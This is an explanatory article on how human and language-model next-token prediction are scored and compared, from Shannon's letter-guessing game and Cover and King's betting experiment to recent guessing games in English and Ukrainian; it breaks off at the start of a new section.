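# Human versus language model accuracy at next-token prediction

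## Next-token prediction and how it is scored

Next-token prediction is the task of predicting the next small piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their training from this task. People attempted similar tasks before these models existed. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a guessing game in which people predicted English text letter by letter. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, observe that training a language model now essentially optimizes its performance at Shannon's game. Researchers have since repeated the game with words and tokens, and Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people predicted web text less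 well than even quite small models. How much such a result means depends on how the predictions are scored, and different scoring methods can give conflicting results.

### What a model predicts

A language model processes and predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress files. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the string abcababc. The most frequent neighboring pair is ab, so a new symbol, d, replaces it and the string becomes dcddc. Now dc is the most frequent pair, so e replaces it and the string becomes ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, but the alphabet has grown from three symbols to five. On real text the procedure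 runs for tens of thousands of rounds, after which most common words are single tokens, while a rare surname may still take three or four. In English, the space before a word is normally part of that word's token.

A model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in several comparisons with people, has about 50,000 tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The usual rule of thumb for English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token (*The Life of a Token*, 2026).

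Given some context, the model computes a number $s_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q(w)=\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model does the same for its whole vocabulary at every step. Because the exponential function is always positive, every token gets some probability, even one that would make no sense in that position. The model outputs this whole distribution, which gives a single guess only if someone picks the most probable token.

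Training uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The probabilities of other tokens matter only indirectly, because they leave less for the correct one. For the next prediction, the model gets the actual text as context, whatever it predicted before, so a wrong guess does not affect the next one. Shlegeris and colleagues ran their guessing game for people in the same way, showing the true token before asking for another guess.

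### The scores

A text consists of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a predictor, human or machine, assigns to token $x_t$ given the tokens before it.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the predictor's single best guess is the actual next token:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[x_t=\arg\max_w q(w\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

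Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually came next, in bits. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit:

$$s_t=-\log_2 q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Log loss, which also goes by the name cross-entropy, is the average surprisal over the text, and lower is better. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log loss:

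$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t,\qquad \text{perplexity}=2^{L}$$

Bits per character is the total surprisal divided by the number of characters $C$ in the text, so it equals $nL/C$. Most training software uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

A tokenizer might split the sentence "The kettle began to whistle." into six tokens, with the full stop as the last. Two predictors see "The" and have to predict the other five tokens, which total 25 characters including spaces. The probabilities in this example are invented.

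| Actual token | Probability from A | Surprisal of A (bits) | Probability from B | Surprisal of B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 1/16 | 4 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| began | 1/8 | 3 | 1/64 | 6 |
| to | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| whistle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| . | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 10 | | 16.46 |

Suppose both predictors rank the actual token first at every position except "kettle" and "began", where they rank some other word first. Each then has a top-1 accuracy of 3 out of 5, or 60%. Predictor A has a log loss of 10/5 = 2 bits, a perplexity of 4, and 10/25 = 0.4 bits per character. Predictor B has a log loss of 3.29 bits, a perplexity of about 9.8, and 0.66 bits per character.

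B is more confident than A wherever both are right, which saves it about 2.5 bits over the three easy tokens. It then loses 9 bits on the two hard ones, where it gave the correct words very low probabilities. Top-1 accuracy doesn't reflect these differences. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) formalize the difference between the two scores in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. Log loss is a strictly proper score, which means that a predictor gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 on the same token score the same.

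A predictor with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that perplexity is 1 for a predictor that always gives the actual token probability 1, equals the vocabulary size for one that spreads its probability evenly, and is infinite for one that ever gives the actual token probability 0. The infinite case never arises for a model with a softmax output, but it is a problem when scoring people, who do treat some continuations as impossible.

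### Entropy and excess loss

Some of the log loss is nobody's fault. After "The" a great many words could follow, and no amount of skill would reveal which one the writer picked. Suppose that, in a given context, the continuations occur with true probabilities $p(w)$. The expected log loss of a predictor $q$ then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{q(w)}}_{\text{log loss}}=\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{p(w)}}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

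The entropy depends only on the text and the context. The excess loss, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains it as the extra bits needed to encode events from one distribution with a code built for another.

The excess loss is never negative, and this is why no predictor can get below the entropy on average. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

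$$\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\;\le\;\log_2\sum_w p(w)\,\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\;\le\;\log_2 1=0$$

The left-hand side is the excess loss with its sign reversed. A predictor can give one continuation more than its true probability only by giving others less, and on average the increase in loss when those others occur outweighs the decrease when the favored one does.

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a race between eight horses. Their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, with 1/64 for each of the remaining four, so the entropy of the outcome is 2 bits. A predictor that gives every horse 1/8 has an expected log loss of 3 bits, so its excess loss is 1 bit. But when one of the 1/64 horses wins, the first predictor's surprisal is only 3 bits, compared with 6 bits for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. Entropy is a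 lower bound only on expected log loss, so a short test can easily put the worse predictor ahead. This matters for human scores because experiments with people are usually short.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for text, but researchers can measure a predictor's log loss, which is an upper limit on the entropy. Better predictors give a tighter limit. The entropy also falls as the context grows, because earlier sentences narrow down later ones. Scheibner and colleagues found that, for most kinds of text they tried, the models' surprisal per character was still falling after about 10,000 characters. A person who sees one paragraph and a model that sees the whole article therefore face different entropies, so a fair comparison has to give both the same context.

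The surprisal of a single word also doesn't show how much of it was avoidable. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) says that nobody can tell how much is excess "without asking humans". That exception assumes that people can give good probabilities when asked, which the finding of Shlegeris and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

### From letters to tokens

Shannon's game used letters and recent experiments use tokens, so the older and newer results need a common unit. Log loss converts cleanly, because the surprisal of a whole string is the sum of the surprisals of its parts, wherever one makes the cuts. Multiplying bits per character by the average number of characters per token gives bits per token. At 4.5 characters per token, a log loss of 1.3 bits per character becomes

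$$1.3\times4.5=5.85\ \text{bits per token},\qquad 2^{5.85}\approx58$$

At 4.5 characters per token, 1.3 bits per character is 5.85 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 58. A perplexity of 20 per token is 4.32 bits per token, or 0.96 bits per character.

An average of 4.5 characters per token is reasonable for ordinary English prose. Scheibner and colleagues counted characters per token for four tokenizers and got 4.3 to 4.8 on web pages, news and encyclopedia articles, and 3.6 to 4.2 on poetry. Small differences in this average change perplexity a lot, because perplexity is exponential in the log loss. The same 1.3 bits per character gives a perplexity of about 37 at 4.0 characters per token and about 76 at 4.8. Comparisons in bits are therefore safer, and a perplexity is hard to interpret without its unit (per letter, per word or per token).

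Top-1 accuracy on letters cannot be converted into top-1 accuracy on tokens. Once someone has read "whist", the next letters are nearly certain, so a person can guess most letters of a text correctly and still miss most of the words. An accuracy of 60% on letters is therefore not comparable to 60% on tokens.

Per-token scores are also not comparable between models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer with longer tokens leaves fewer but harder predictions. Dividing by characters or bytes, which are equivalent for plain English, puts the scores on one scale. Schaeffer and Koyejo warn that this scale still depends on the tokenizer. They scored untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary, and found that a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best bits per byte on English web text. The models had learned nothing, but byte-pair encoding had already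 turned common strings into single tokens, which alone makes common text more probable. This is a serious problem for choosing between tokenizers but a small one for comparing models with people, where the tokenizer counts as part of the system being tested.

### Author, reader and model

In these comparisons, a human reader and a model each guess how a text continues, given the same words by a human author. In headlines about models beating "humans" at predicting text, the humans are the readers. The author isn't scored, and may already know what comes next, as whoever wrote the kettle sentence may have known from the start that the kettle would whistle. Writing a sensible continuation is also a different task from assigning probabilities to all the continuations someone else might have written, so a reader's poor score doesn't directly measure what people can write.

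GPT-2 outputs about 50,000 probabilities at every position. A person writing down one probability per second would need almost 14 hours to do the same for a single token. Researchers therefore have to estimate a reader's probabilities indirectly, for instance from the number of guesses the reader needs, from bets, from the odds the reader gives between two candidate tokens, or from the share of a group who name a particular word. People also read unexpected words more slowly, and *Clozing the Gap* (2026) uses reading times to test estimates of how predictable each word was.

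Each of these methods makes its own assumptions, so a human log loss depends on the method as well as the reader. The problem is worst for improbable words. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that asking a group of people for the next word cannot reliably estimate low probabilities. With forty people, a word whose probability is one in a thousand will usually not be guessed by anyone. Log loss is very sensitive to the probabilities of such words. In the kettle example, two of the five tokens account for 16 of predictor B's 16.46 bits.

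## Letter-guessing and betting games

Counting how often letters follow one another gives a rough estimate of the entropy of English, but only for short contexts, because a run of twenty letters hardly ever occurs twice. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon avoided this problem by using people as predictors. Speakers of a language know a great deal about its statistics, even though they can't write that knowledge down, and they use it to fill in missing letters or finish a friend's sentence.

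### Shannon's game

Shannon picked a short passage that the subject had not seen before, written in an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In the simplest version, the subject guessed each letter once, learned the right answer and moved on. In one sample, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%. The errors came mostly at the start of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

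A second version gives more information because the subject keeps guessing each letter until the guess is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses, which is the rank of the actual letter in the subject's order of preference. One passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". In "reverse", the first r took 15 guesses and the v took 17, but after "rev" the next three letters took one guess each and the last took two. Over the whole 102-symbol passage, the subject needed one guess for 79 symbols, two guesses for 8, and more than five for another 8.

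The ranks contain all the information in the text. Shannon showed this by imagining that the subject has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of ranks, the twin could recover the passage by guessing as many times as the rank indicates at each position and writing down the last guess. The list therefore has the same entropy as the text, and it is much easier to analyze because most of the ranks are 1.

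For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. A similar test gave the subject 100 letters of context. The table shows some of the results, with bounds in bits per letter. The first two rows come from frequency tables instead of guesses.

| Letters known | Right on the first guess | Upper bound | Lower bound |
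|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 4.03 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 29% | 3.42 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 51% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 67% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 60% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 80% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

With 100 letters of context, the subject guessed 80 of 100 letters correctly on the first try. The dip from 67% to 60% between 9 and 14 letters of context is noise, since each percentage is based on only 100 letters.

### From ranks to bits

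Let $q_i$ be the share of letters that took $i$ guesses, and let $H$ be the entropy per letter for that length of context. Shannon proved that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\;\le\;\; H\;\;\le\;\;-\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

with $q_{28}$ equal to zero.

The upper bound is the log loss of a simple predictor that, at every position, gives the subject's $i$-th guess probability $q_i$. The $i$-th guess is right in a share $q_i$ of cases, with surprisal $-\log_2 q_i$, so the average surprisal is the sum on the right. No predictor can have an average surprisal below the entropy, so the sum is at least $H$. The bound holds even if the subject guesses badly, because bad guessing only raises the sum.

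To derive the lower bound, let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_{27}$ be the true probabilities of the 27 symbols at a given position. Any such list is a mixture of flat distributions, one over the top symbol, one over the top two, and so on. The flat distribution over the top $i$ symbols has weight $i(p_i-p_{i+1})$ and entropy $\log_2 i$. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, so the entropy at this position is at least $\sum_i i(p_i-p_{i+1})\log_2 i$. If the subject always guesses in order of true probability, averaging this bound over all positions replaces each $p_i$ with $q_i$.

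Take a game in which 80% of letters need one guess, 10% need two and 10% need three, so that $q=(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)$. The upper bound is

$$0.8\times0.32+0.1\times3.32+0.1\times3.32=0.92\ \text{bits}$$

In the lower bound the first term is zero because $\log_2 1=0$, and the second is zero because $q_2=q_3$. The third gives

$$3\times(0.1-0)\times\log_2 3=0.48\ \text{bits}$$

Two different texts would produce these same ranks. In one, every letter has three candidates with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the entropy is 0.92 bits per letter. In the other, 70% of the letters are certain and the remaining 30% are each equally likely to be any of three letters. The first guess is again right 80% of the time (0.7 plus a third of 0.3), but the entropy is only 0.48 bits per letter.

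Shannon's published entropy bounds for 100 letters of context, 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter, depend on how one spreads a few counts over 26 ranks, because only twenty letters in that test took more than one guess. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, recomputed the bounds from the raw counts and got 1.24 and 0.65, or 1.43 and 0.68 with a crude smoothing of his own. The lower bound also holds only for a subject who guesses in the ideal order. A real person makes mistakes in the order, which raise the computed figure, possibly above the true entropy. Some rough calculations convinced Shannon that the slack in the inequality more than makes up for this.

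### Why the upper bound understates people

The log loss given for people in this game is usually the upper bound, which makes them look worse at prediction than they are. A language model outputs new probabilities at every position, but the upper bound uses one set of probabilities for the whole test, whether the subject was sure of the letter or had no idea.

*Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* reports that entropy falls from about 4 bits at the first letter of a word to 0.6 or 0.7 bits by the fifth. Subjects know that the letter after "whist" is easy to guess and the letter after a space is hard, but the ranks of their guesses don't record this. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) draws a general distinction between estimating a distribution and producing a best response. Shannon's subjects only produced best responses, so the game gives bounds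 on entropy and not a log loss.

Mahoney measured how much error comes from estimating log loss from guess ranks alone by using a computer program as the subject. The program, a small neural network for compressing text, predicted each character from the five before it. Because it output probabilities, he could compute its actual log loss, and he could also sort the probabilities to find how many guesses it would have needed. On Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the actual log loss was 2.06 bits per character, while the ranks alone gave a lower bound of 1.42 and an upper bound of 2.45. Taking the upper bound as the program's score would therefore have overstated its log loss by 0.39 bits per character.

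The overstatement also grew as the program improved, from 0.10 bits after 10,000 characters of the novel to 0.30 after 100,000. Mahoney suggests that a better predictor's confidence varies more from letter to letter, so a fixed set of probabilities fits it less well. If people predict better than his program, the upper bound may overstate their log loss by at least as much. The program's log loss lay about 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one, and the same position between the human bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 would be about 1.0 bits. He concluded that the entropy of English is probably 1.1 bits per character or less. Applying results from a program that sees five letters to people who understand the sentence is a guess, but comparing a human upper bound with a model's log loss clearly puts people at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would score the model on ranks too, or get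 probabilities from people.

### Betting instead of guessing

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King estimated people's probabilities for the next letter of a text by having them bet on it. The idea goes back to Kelly, who showed in 1956 that a gambler with inside information about a random event can grow their money exponentially by betting at fair odds, and that the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the gambler receives the information. In a text, the preceding letters are the inside information.

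Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, sets out the argument for a series of horse races, and it carries over directly to letters. A bettor starts with one dollar. Before each letter the bettor divides all the money among the 27 symbols, putting a fraction $b(x)$ on symbol $x$. The house pays 27-for-1 on the symbol that comes next and keeps the rest. These odds are fair if all symbols are equally likely, and someone who spreads the money evenly neither gains nor loses. If the actual letter is $x_t$, the bettor's money changes by a factor of $27\,b(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. After $n$ letters it is

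$$S_n=27^n\prod_{t=1}^{n}b(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Taking base-2 logarithms and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n=\log_2 27+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 b(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\log_2 27-L$$

where $L$ is the log loss of the bets, read as probabilities. Rearranged,

$$L=\log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

The log loss is therefore 4.75 bits minus the average number of times the money doubles per letter. Suppose a bettor starts with one dollar and puts 90% on the right letter, then only 5% on the right letter at the next position. The dollar grows to $24.30 and then to $32.80. That is 5.04 doublings over two letters, or 2.52 per letter, so the log loss is 2.24 bits. The average of the two surprisals, 0.15 and 4.32 bits, is also 2.24 bits.

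The betting game is scored by log loss, a strictly proper score, so people have a reason to bet what they believe. Unlike Shannon's subjects, bettors can put nearly all their money on one letter after "whist" and spread it widely after a space.

Twelve Stanford students and professors bet on 75 letters from one sentence of *Jefferson the Virginian*, the book Shannon had used. They could read the whole book up to that point and had statistical models to help them. They spent an average of about five hours each, or four minutes a letter, and their log losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character.

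| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Average of the 12 subjects | 1.59 |
| Figure from the subjects' average winnings | 1.34 |
| Best subject | 1.29 |
| All 12 subjects combined | 1.25 |

The often-quoted 1.34 comes from the average winnings of Cover and King's twelve subjects, and it mostly reflects the best subject's score. Winnings grow exponentially, so the richest bettor dominates the average. If the other eleven had won nothing, the average would still give a log loss of $1.29+\log_2(12)/75$, which is 1.34. A typical subject scored 1.59, and the subjects were highly motivated and had a lot of help. The best subject's 1.29 is also partly luck, because Cover and King could identify the best of the twelve only after seeing the results.

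The test was also very short. To see how typical a single sentence can be, Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, ran one entropy-estimating algorithm on 75-character pieces of five Jane Austen sentences. For each piece, the algorithm had more than two million characters of Austen to draw on. The estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits per character, so the choice of sentence matters about as much as the choice of subject did in the betting game. Cover and King ran a second experiment on 220 letters from a psychology book. Its two subjects scored 1.26 and 1.30, which suggests that the Jefferson sentence was not unusual, though two subjects is a small sample.

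Mahoney points out that people tend to bet too much on unlikely events, as they do when they buy lottery tickets, and that this inflates their log loss in betting games. A bettor who puts 1% on each of twenty implausible letters has only 80% left for the plausible ones, which adds 0.32 bits to the loss every time a plausible letter comes up. Betting lets people set their own probabilities instead of relying on fixed ones, but the score still depends on how well they handle odds as well as on what they know about English.

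### Rough parity with a recurrent network

For a long time people predicted text better than computer programs did, and in the mid-1990s Kontoyiannis tried to explain why. The best combined human figures were 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character, compared with 1.75 for a word-based model built from more than 500 million words and about 1.46 for the best compression program. He argued that people follow the meaning of a passage over long distances, while the programs kept track of a few characters at most. He also quoted Cover's opinion that a computer able to compress text as well as the best human could fairly be said to understand it.

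About forty years after the betting experiment, the machine-learning researcher Ben Krause tested a recurrent neural network on the same 75 letters. This type of network reads a text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Krause had trained it on Wikipedia articles. Like the subjects, it had the earlier part of the book as context. It scored 1.44 bits per character with its weights fixed, and 1.31 when it updated them while reading, to adapt to Malone's style.

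The adapting network thus beat the average subject by a wide margin and roughly tied the best one on this one-sentence test. Over 75 letters, a difference of 0.02 bits per character is only 1.5 bits in total, and one bettor being a little bolder on a single letter could account for all of it. The gap to the twelve combined subjects is only 4.5 bits. The network was at a disadvantage because modern Wikipedia is not much like a 1948 biography, and the people were at a disadvantage because they had to put numbers on their hunches. Later language models are much stronger than this network.

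### The guessing game on a larger scale

Shannon's figure of 1.3 bits comes from very few people. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, cite a report that his wife was the only subject. They also list small later repetitions with higher results: 1.63 and 1.67 bits for two subjects in 1968, about 1.6 for one subject in 1998, and 1.62 to 3.00 for eight people who guessed letters from four books. For their own, much larger version, they paid 683 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to guess sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* letter by letter, and collected 172,954 predictions.

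In each session, participants could make only as many guesses as the sentence had letters, so they usually ran out before the sentence ended. The share of letters guessed correctly on the first try rose from under 20% at the first letter to nearly 80% after a hundred letters, about the same as for Shannon's subject. When Ren and colleagues used all the sessions, the upper bound reached 1.41 bits at the 70th letter.

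To test how far a small sample can mislead, they drew random sets of 100 sessions from their data, matching the hundred samples Shannon had for each length of context, and estimated the entropy from each set. The estimates averaged 1.34, and the middle 90% ran from 1.12 to 1.47. Sets of 1,000 sessions averaged 1.41. Small samples therefore give estimates that are unreliable and, on average, too low, because they miss rare ranks. A letter that takes twenty guesses may come up once in several hundred letters, so a small sample usually has none. The upper bound then assigns that rank a probability of zero, which adds nothing to the estimate, whereas a real bettor would have to keep some money in reserve for such letters. Shannon's 1.3 may be too low for this reason, but the fixed probabilities raise the estimate, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel.

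The figure usually cited from the experiment, 1.22, is based on a selected subset of sessions. Ren and colleagues argued that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so they kept the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter, roughly the better half. They then fitted a curve to the upper bounds for contexts of up to 70 letters and extended it to an infinitely long context. Some online subjects are bored, careless or not fluent in English, and leaving them out is reasonable if the question is how well an attentive reader can predict. But the number of guesses also depends on luck and on how easy the sentence was, so selecting by results keeps lucky sessions as well as skillful ones. The Ukrainian experiment shows how much this can matter.

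### Ukrainian news and language models

Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, repeated the game in Ukrainian and ran language models on the same sentences. The 136 sentences came from five articles published in the newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda* between August 2025 and January 2026. The models' training data ended before then, so they could not have seen the articles. The 184 volunteers, mostly recruited through the messaging service Telegram, each saw the first 70 characters of a sentence and guessed the rest one letter at a time, with a limited number of guesses.

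The researchers first removed 30 sessions with suspiciously good results, because some volunteers had said the full sentences were easy to look up online. Then they dropped the worst 65% of the remaining sessions. That left 233 of 663 sessions, which gave an upper bound of 1.20 bits per character. They also published the bounds that other cutoffs would have given.

| Worst sessions dropped | Sessions left | Upper bound (bits per character) |
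|---|---|---|
| None | 663 | 1.83 |
| 30% | 465 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 332 | 1.38 |
| 65% | 233 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 133 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 67 | 0.33 |

The models included versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.98 bits per character, the 4-billion version 0.83, the 12-billion version 0.76 and the 27-billion version 0.72. By the researchers' chosen figure, even the smallest Gemma predicted the news better than the volunteers did.

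The human estimate keeps falling as the cutoff rises, by roughly a tenth of a bit for each further 10% of sessions dropped, and faster toward the end. At an 80% cutoff the volunteers would be ahead of the smallest Gemma, and at 90% they would be far ahead of every model. Lavreniuk and colleagues chose 65% partly because it gave one of the narrowest confidence intervals, and partly because they thought volunteers are less attentive than the paid workers Ren and colleagues had used. The result would have been 1.38 bits with the 50% cutoff of the English experiment. At 65% the estimate is 1.20 bits, which falls just outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.19. They attribute this to the small sample, which pulls the resampled estimates downward.

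Selection alone can produce a good score. A session yielded about 25 letters on average. If every volunteer had an 80% chance of guessing any letter right the first time, scores between 18 and 22 out of 25 would be common by chance. Keeping only the top third would leave a group that averaged above 80%, even though each member's true rate was 80%. The sentences also differ in difficulty, so the surviving sessions probably include a disproportionate number of easy ones, while the models had to predict all the sentences.

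The untrimmed 1.83 isn't a fair figure for people either. The prize draw rewarded volunteers for the number of sessions they completed, regardless of how well they guessed, which gave them a reason to rush. Nearly three in ten of the volunteers' sessions in the data were incomplete. An attentive reader of Ukrainian would presumably score somewhere between 1.20 and 1.83, but the data don't show where.

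The volunteers and the models also saw different text. The volunteers got only capital letters, with spaces in place of all punctuation, while the models got the sentences as the newspaper had printed them. Capitals and commas are useful clues, since a capital in the middle of a sentence often means a name. But the models also had to predict them, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Context was better matched, because the researchers counted the models' loss only on tokens that started after the 70th character. However, the human estimate covers only characters 70 to 110, and volunteers who used up their guesses early contributed nothing to the later characters.

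The volunteers were also at a disadvantage because they were scored with fixed probabilities and the models were not. If the volunteers' true log loss was 60% of the way from their lower bound to their upper bound, as it was for Mahoney's program, it would be about 0.96 bits. That is about the same as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and a quarter of a bit worse than the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger models' lead therefore looks solid unless one accepts the extreme cutoffs, but the smallest model's lead could be an effect of the scoring.

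The estimate of 0.96 depends on the volunteers' lower bound of 0.599, and the paper has a problem there. The formula that Lavreniuk and colleagues print for it is

$$\sum_i q_i\log_2 i$$

and they attribute it to Shannon. It is a valid lower bound for an ideal guesser, because a letter in rank $i$ has at least $i-1$ letters that are no less likely, and so can't have a probability above $1/i$. But it is weaker than Shannon's bound. For the game with $q=(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ it gives 0.26 bits, where Shannon's formula gives 0.48. On Shannon's own counts for 100 letters of context it gives 0.41, where his formula gives 0.65.

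The nearly equal lower bounds for Ukrainian (0.599) and English (0.6) cannot be compared until someone checks the Ukrainian researchers' published code, because the formula printed in their paper contains a mistake. If they used that formula to calculate their figure, the agreement means nothing, and Shannon's formula would give a much higher lower bound for Ukrainian. But the mistake may be only in the text, since the Ukrainian lower bound is half the upper one. Shannon's formula gives about that ratio on his data, whereas the printed formula gives a third.

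The human lower bound comes from the guesses of people, who are not ideal predictors, so the entropy of the text can be lower. Lavreniuk and colleagues noticed that the best models came close to this bound and took this as a sign that the models had overfitted to news, but a model can come that close without overfitting. A model specialized in news may well do worse on other kinds of writing, but its low log loss on articles published after its training still reflects genuine prediction.

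### How far back the context reaches

Except for Cover and King's, these figures for people apply to short contexts. Shannon's subject saw at most 100 letters, and Ren and colleagues' curve used 70. Lavreniuk and colleagues defended their range of 70 to 110 characters by pointing out that the English curve at 70 letters is already within about 1% of its limit. Cover and King's subjects had all the preceding text of the book, but they bet on only one sentence, so the experiment could not measure how much the book had helped.

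Scheibner and colleagues found that log loss declined out to about 10,000 characters of context, which makes it doubtful that the curve flattens so early. At 100 characters, their four models' scores on web pages fell between Shannon's two bounds. The models disagreed noticeably below that length, but three of them agreed almost perfectly past 1,000 characters. Poetry was an exception to the decline, with a higher log loss that did seem to reach a plateau.

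As the context grows, the models give an increasing share of tokens a probability close to 1, and the remaining tokens also become somewhat more predictable. These two changes contribute about equally to the decline. To check whether the decline reflected a quirk of the models instead of the text, Scheibner and colleagues also counted, without using any model, how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. In the web pages, knowing one character still gave a small but measurable amount of information about another one thousands of characters away.

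A human score of 1.2 or 1.3 bits therefore comes from someone who has read a sentence or two. The letter games haven't tested how much a reader could gain from several more pages, because nobody has had people guess letters in the same text with 100 characters of context and again with 10,000.

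## Guessing the single most likely next token

The simplest way to test a person and a language model on the same tokens is to compare their top-1 accuracy. Each makes one guess per token, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate anyone's probabilities, the step that caused most of the trouble in the letter games.

No guesser can reach 100%. If a guess $g$ has true probability $p(g)$ in some context, it is right with exactly that probability, so

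$$P(\text{guess is right})=p(g)\;\le\;\max_w p(w)$$

The best possible accuracy on a text is therefore the average, over all positions, of the true probability of the most likely token. Nobody knows this maximum for any kind of text, but a model's accuracy on text it has not seen gives a rough lower bound.

### The Redwood Research game

Shlegeris and colleagues ran their guessing game at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They built a website that showed each player a random passage from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The player typed a guess for each token in turn and saw the right answer after every guess. The site accepted only guesses that were tokens in the vocabulary.

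Sixty people played for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisors of the lab, and the rest came from a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Together they made 18,530 guesses, and 29% were right. The 38 players who made at least 50 guesses scored 30%.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller with 125 million parameters, still scored higher than all sixty players. If GPT-3's score reflects genuine prediction, the highest achievable accuracy on this kind of text is at least about 56%, and the players reached roughly half that.

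These figures come from the paper's 2024 revision. The 2022 version by Shlegeris and colleagues used different small models and reported 49% accuracy for GPT-3. In that version, one player beat the smallest model, Fairseq-125M, but guessed only 70 tokens. With 70 guesses and a true accuracy of 29%, the standard error is more than 5 percentage points, so it is unsurprising that one of sixty players scored that high by luck.

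Seven players each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours, or about 36 seconds a guess. Their scores were 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues took this as a sign that people don't improve quickly with practice. The standard error for 500 guesses is about 2 percentage points, so most of the spread among the seven could be chance. But total scores are a weak test of learning, because a player who rose from 25% in the first hour to 33% in the last would also average about 29%. Comparing each player's early and late guesses would be a better test, although differences in passage difficulty would add noise.

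The incentives were also weak, since an hourly wage pays the same for a careless guess as for a careful one. But the players from the lab presumably wanted to do well, and the seven who kept going for hours were hardly rushing, so laziness seems unlikely to explain a 27-point gap.

### Invisible tokens, memorized pages and word fragments

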